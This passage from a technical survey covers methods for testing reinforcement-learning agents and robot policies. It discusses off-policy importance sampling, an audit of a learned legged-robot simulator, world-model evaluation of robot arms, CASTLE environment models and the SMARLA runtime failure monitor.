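Importance sampling also gives no estimate for an action missing from the records. Suppose a company recorded drivers who always drove forwards into a parking bay, and its new agent reverses in half of its episodes. The calculation leaves out that half, including any collisions while reversing. The weights would average about 0.5 instead of about 1, but when weights vary this much, the tester could easily miss the discrepancy.

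Several refinements reduce the variation. One weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, because later actions cannot affect it. This helps little with collisions, which usually come at the end of an episode. Another refinement divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. Doubly robust estimators combine the records with predictions from a learned model, and are unbiased if either the model or the behaviour policy's probabilities are correct.

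### Why these estimates rarely reveal rare failures

A tester can estimate a failure rate instead of a return by setting G to 1 for a failed episode and 0 for a pass. Suppose the agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, and the tester has 10,000 recorded episodes of 50 steps with the 90% agreement described above. About 52 of them match the agent at every step, and each has a weight of 194. There is a 95% chance that none of the 52 is a failure, in which case the estimated failure rate is zero. If one of them is a failure, the estimate is 1.9%, about 19 times the true rate. To claim with 95% confidence that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 episodes, the tester would need 3,000 matching episodes without a failure, which would require about 582,000 recorded episodes.

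Uesato and colleagues also reweighted their results, but they ran the agent itself and changed only how often each starting configuration came up. Each episode therefore needed one ratio instead of 50.

Even an accurate estimate is only a single number, so a developer can't use it to locate the agent's failures or choose new situations to test. DELTA makes more use of fixed records by training a challenger on them, but it still compares the two agents in a simulator.

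### An audit of a learned simulator for a walking robot

Instead of reweighting the records, a tester can train a world model on them and run the agent inside it. DreamTest confirms every failure by running it, but this approach has no such check, so the model's mistakes would go uncorrected.

*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026), an audit finished in November 2026, gives an idea of how serious those mistakes can be. It examined the Robotic World Model, a neural network that simulates a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The model takes the robot's recent states and joint commands, predicts the state a fiftieth of a second later, and uses that prediction as input for the next one. A second network predicts when a fall ends the episode. The model's developers use it to train walking policies.

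The developers released one trained model and a 10,000-row recording of 200 seconds of simulated walking, in which the robot never falls. Singh rebuilt the model, checked that the rebuild matched the released code exactly, and trained new versions on this recording. Singh then trained policies inside the learned simulators and ran them in a separate model of the robot, built by hand in the physics engine MuJoCo. The developers' own policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in the MuJoCo model.

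Three of Singh's rebuilt simulators each used a single network for the robot's motion. In these simulators, at most 0.2% of 512 episodes ended in a fall, but in the physics model the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. The released model did better, but it also failed to predict falls.

| | Singh's rebuilt single-network simulators | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The released recording | Unpublished |
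| Falls in physics by policies trained inside it | All 80 episodes | 10% of episodes in a pilot, 37% in a later study |
| Real falls it predicted from the true preceding states | 0% to 12% | None of 8 |

Singh suggests that the rebuilt simulators missed falls because their fall predictor learned from a recording that contained none. This may not explain the released model's misses, because only the development team knows what data it learned from.

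The policies in this experiment had also trained inside the simulators, so they could have learned to exploit the simulators' errors. In imagined episodes, the failing policies reached states 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those the developers' policy reached. A tester with a finished agent doesn't optimise it against the simulator, so the results might be less extreme. But if the records contain no falls, the simulator will probably miss this agent's falls too.

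### Accurate predictions and false failures

A learned simulator can also produce false failures. Singh generated 6 million transitions with the physics model, including noisy and random motion, and trained new simulators on them. One of these predicted the physics model's behavior more accurately than the released model did at 1, 8 and 100 steps ahead. Yet the developers' policy fell in 39% of episodes in this simulator and in none in the released model. A tester who chose the simulator with the lower prediction error would have reported that a reliable policy often falls.

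Single-step prediction error is an especially poor guide. Singh compared models trained on their own successive predictions with models trained by teacher forcing, which supplies the true state before every prediction. The second row shows the error of the teacher-forced models divided by the error of the models trained on their own predictions.

| Steps predicted | 1 | 24 | 100 | 368 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
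| Relative error of teacher forcing | 0.90 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

Teacher forcing performs 10% better after one step but five times worse after 368 steps, because it never trains the network to handle its own errors. Those errors become part of the input as soon as the simulator runs without real data.

The released model estimates uncertainty from the disagreement among its five prediction heads. At 100 steps, this disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the actual error, so a tester could use it to decide which imagined episodes to distrust. But the disagreement was much too small to serve as a margin of error. Only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with the 68% expected of a well-calibrated estimate.

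The most promising check was to run a trusted policy inside the simulator. Across the released model and 18 adjusted copies, this check ranked the simulators by how well their policies walked more accurately than prediction error eight steps ahead did. Singh warns that the check may only measure how far each copy had moved from the released model. The check also requires a policy whose real behaviour the tester already knows. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, and no policy ran on a physical robot.

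### Testing robot arms in generated video

Other researchers have compared learned simulators with physical trials, mostly for robot arms. Their simulators are world models that take a camera image and the policy's actions and generate video of what should follow. A person or another model then judges from the video whether the robot succeeded.

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that evaluating policies in a world model preserved their ranking. The generated arm movements closely matched real video, but realistic contact with objects was still difficult to generate. That is a serious weakness for testing, because whether a robot grasps a cup or knocks it over depends on contact.

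*WorldEval* (2025) reports similar success on a larger scale. It trained a video model on 1,400 recorded robot trajectories and found that the model's results correlated strongly with policies' performance in more than 1,000 physical trials.

Most of these comparisons use two measures, which the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) explains. The Pearson correlation is close to 1 when the predicted success rates rise linearly with the real ones. Rank violation measures how badly the model misorders pairs of policies, with more weight on pairs whose real success rates differ widely. Both can be perfect even when the predictions are badly wrong. Suppose three policies succeed in 50%, 60% and 70% of real trials, and a world model predicts 75%, 85% and 95%. The correlation is exactly 1 and there is no rank violation, but the model predicts that the best policy fails in 5% of trials instead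 of 30%.

This kind of error occurs in practice. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models on three tasks, such as putting a banana in a box, and both made the tasks easier for the policies than they were in reality. An improved training method gave better correlation and ranking but did not remove this optimism. The comparison used only five physical runs for each combination of task and policy.

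*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (October 2026), which aims to model failures as well as successes, reports the highest correlation, 0.983, and a rank violation of 0.002. It compared six policies in 90 sessions each. The world model received the first image and the sequence of actions from each session, so the policies did not have to react to generated images. The actions may also have revealed the outcome. For example, if a gripper misses a cup and tries again, the sequence includes the second attempt. The result therefore shows that the model can reconstruct how a known sequence of actions turned out, which is easier than predicting what an agent would do in a situation it has never faced. GPT-5 judged success from the videos, so any errors in its judgement also affect the predicted rates.

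*RoboScape* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.953, but it used a conventional simulator as the reference. The policies were also versions of one policy saved at different stages of training on a lifting task, and it is easier to tell an early version from a finished one than to tell two good agents apart.

For testers, *PlayWorld* (2026) is more informative because it compares how policies fail as well as how often. Its world model learned from a robot's autonomous play, and the success rates it predicted correlated with the real ones at about 0.88. People also labelled the kinds of failure in physical and generated runs, and the proportions matched closely. *PlayWorld* gives examples of hallucinated success, in which the generated video shows a task succeeding when the real attempt would fail. Testers miss these failures because they have no reason to recheck a run that appears to succeed.

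Matching proportions do not show that the same starting situation leads to the same failure in the world model and on the robot. These experiments also provide little evidence about rare failures. *PlayWorld* used 20 physical runs per policy, and a failure that occurs in 1% of runs has only an 18% chance of appearing in 20. A world model of this quality can help a developer choose between policies that fail often. To find failures in a good policy, a developer could use the model as a surrogate, then check on the robot whether the predicted failures occur.

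### Learning a model small enough to analyse

A generated video is hard to analyse because the model behind it has no readable list of states. Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics*, learn a much simpler model with a limited number of states. Their method, CASTLE, works as follows:

1. Record episodes, for example while an agent is training. Some of them must succeed.
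2. If a state contains many numbers, reduce it to the few that best predict the agent's action.
3. Group similar states, and mark the groups that represent a start, a goal or a failure.
4. Arrange the episodes in a tree, in which episodes that begin with the same groups and actions share a branch.
5. Merge points in the tree if what followed them was statistically similar. Convert the counts of what happened next into probabilities.
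6. Use the model to compute the policy most likely to succeed, run that policy in the environment, and add the new episodes to the records. Repeat from step 4.

Suppose firing a lander's engine led to a safe landing in 18 of 20 episodes from one point in the tree and 17 of 20 from another. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the method can treat the two points as one state if their other continuations are also similar.

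A program called a probabilistic model checker can then calculate, for any state and action in the model, the best achievable chance of completing the task. If the agent crashes from a state where the model gives another action a 95% chance of success, for example, the crash was probably avoidable. The accuracy of the calculation depends on the grouping, because two states in the same group may have different chances of success.

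The models were accurate enough to solve Cart Pole, Mountain Car, Acrobot and Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, an agent using the learned model earned rewards similar to or higher than those of deep reinforcement learning policies. The conference version, *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (2024), used such models to test pairs of agents. It ran both agents on tests chosen to cover different parts of the model and found significant differences in how often they failed.

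However, CASTLE does not work from recorded data alone, because step 6 runs new episodes in the environment. Tappler and colleagues expect the first model to be inaccurate and rely on these episodes to correct it. A hospital could build the first model from its records, but it could run step 6 only by treating patients according to that model.

### Watching a deployed agent

Testing will miss some failures, so runtime monitoring is meant to predict them while the agent is in use. If the warning comes early enough, a human driver can take over or an emergency brake can stop the car.

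In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a monitor from the state groups and random forest used in their search method, STARLA. At each step, the monitor lists the groups that have occurred so far in the episode and estimates the probability of failure.

The monitor can raise an alarm when the estimate itself reaches a threshold, or when the upper or lower end of a 95% confidence interval does. The interval is

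mean ± 1.96 × σ / √m,

where m is the number of decision trees in the forest and σ is the standard deviation of their predictions. With 100 trees, a mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.3, the interval runs from 0.39 to 0.51. If the threshold is 0.5, the upper end triggers an alarm and the mean does not. Zolfagharian and colleagues use the upper end because they prefer an early warning, even if it causes more false alarms.

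This interval measures only how much the trees' predictions differ. With 10,000 trees instead of 100, it would be a tenth as wide, even though the monitor had learned from the same episodes. The interval can therefore be narrow even in a situation that the training data barely covers. When the agent reaches a state that belongs to no known group, the monitor can stop the episode or ignore the state. Zolfagharian and colleagues ignored such states because few occurred in their experiments. Ignoring them is riskier for an agent trained in a simulator and deployed in the real world, where unfamiliar states are likely to be more common.

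In tests on Cart Pole, Mountain Car and a highway driving task, the monitor reportedly predicted failures accurately about halfway through an episode, with a low rate of false alarms. Even a low rate can be a problem when failures are rare. Suppose an agent fails once in 10,000 episodes, and the monitor catches every failure but also raises an alarm in 1% of safe episodes. It will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, and a human driver may stop taking the alarms seriously.

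Zolfagharian and colleagues call the method black-box, but like STARLA, it needs the agent's action values and a limited set of possible actions. It also requires an agent that always chooses the same action in the same state.

The monitor mainly needs recorded episodes labelled as safe or unsafe, including enough failures to learn from. Zolfagharian and colleagues obtained these episodes by running each agent from many starting states in a simulator.

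| Task | Recorded episodes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 2,200 | 215 |
| Mountain Car | 2,200 | 279 |
| Highway driving | 4,000 | 222 |

These agents failed in 6% to 13% of the recorded episodes. Without a simulator, a developer would have to wait for 215 real failures to train a comparable monitor. An agent that fails once in 10,000 episodes would need about 2.15 million episodes to produce that many.
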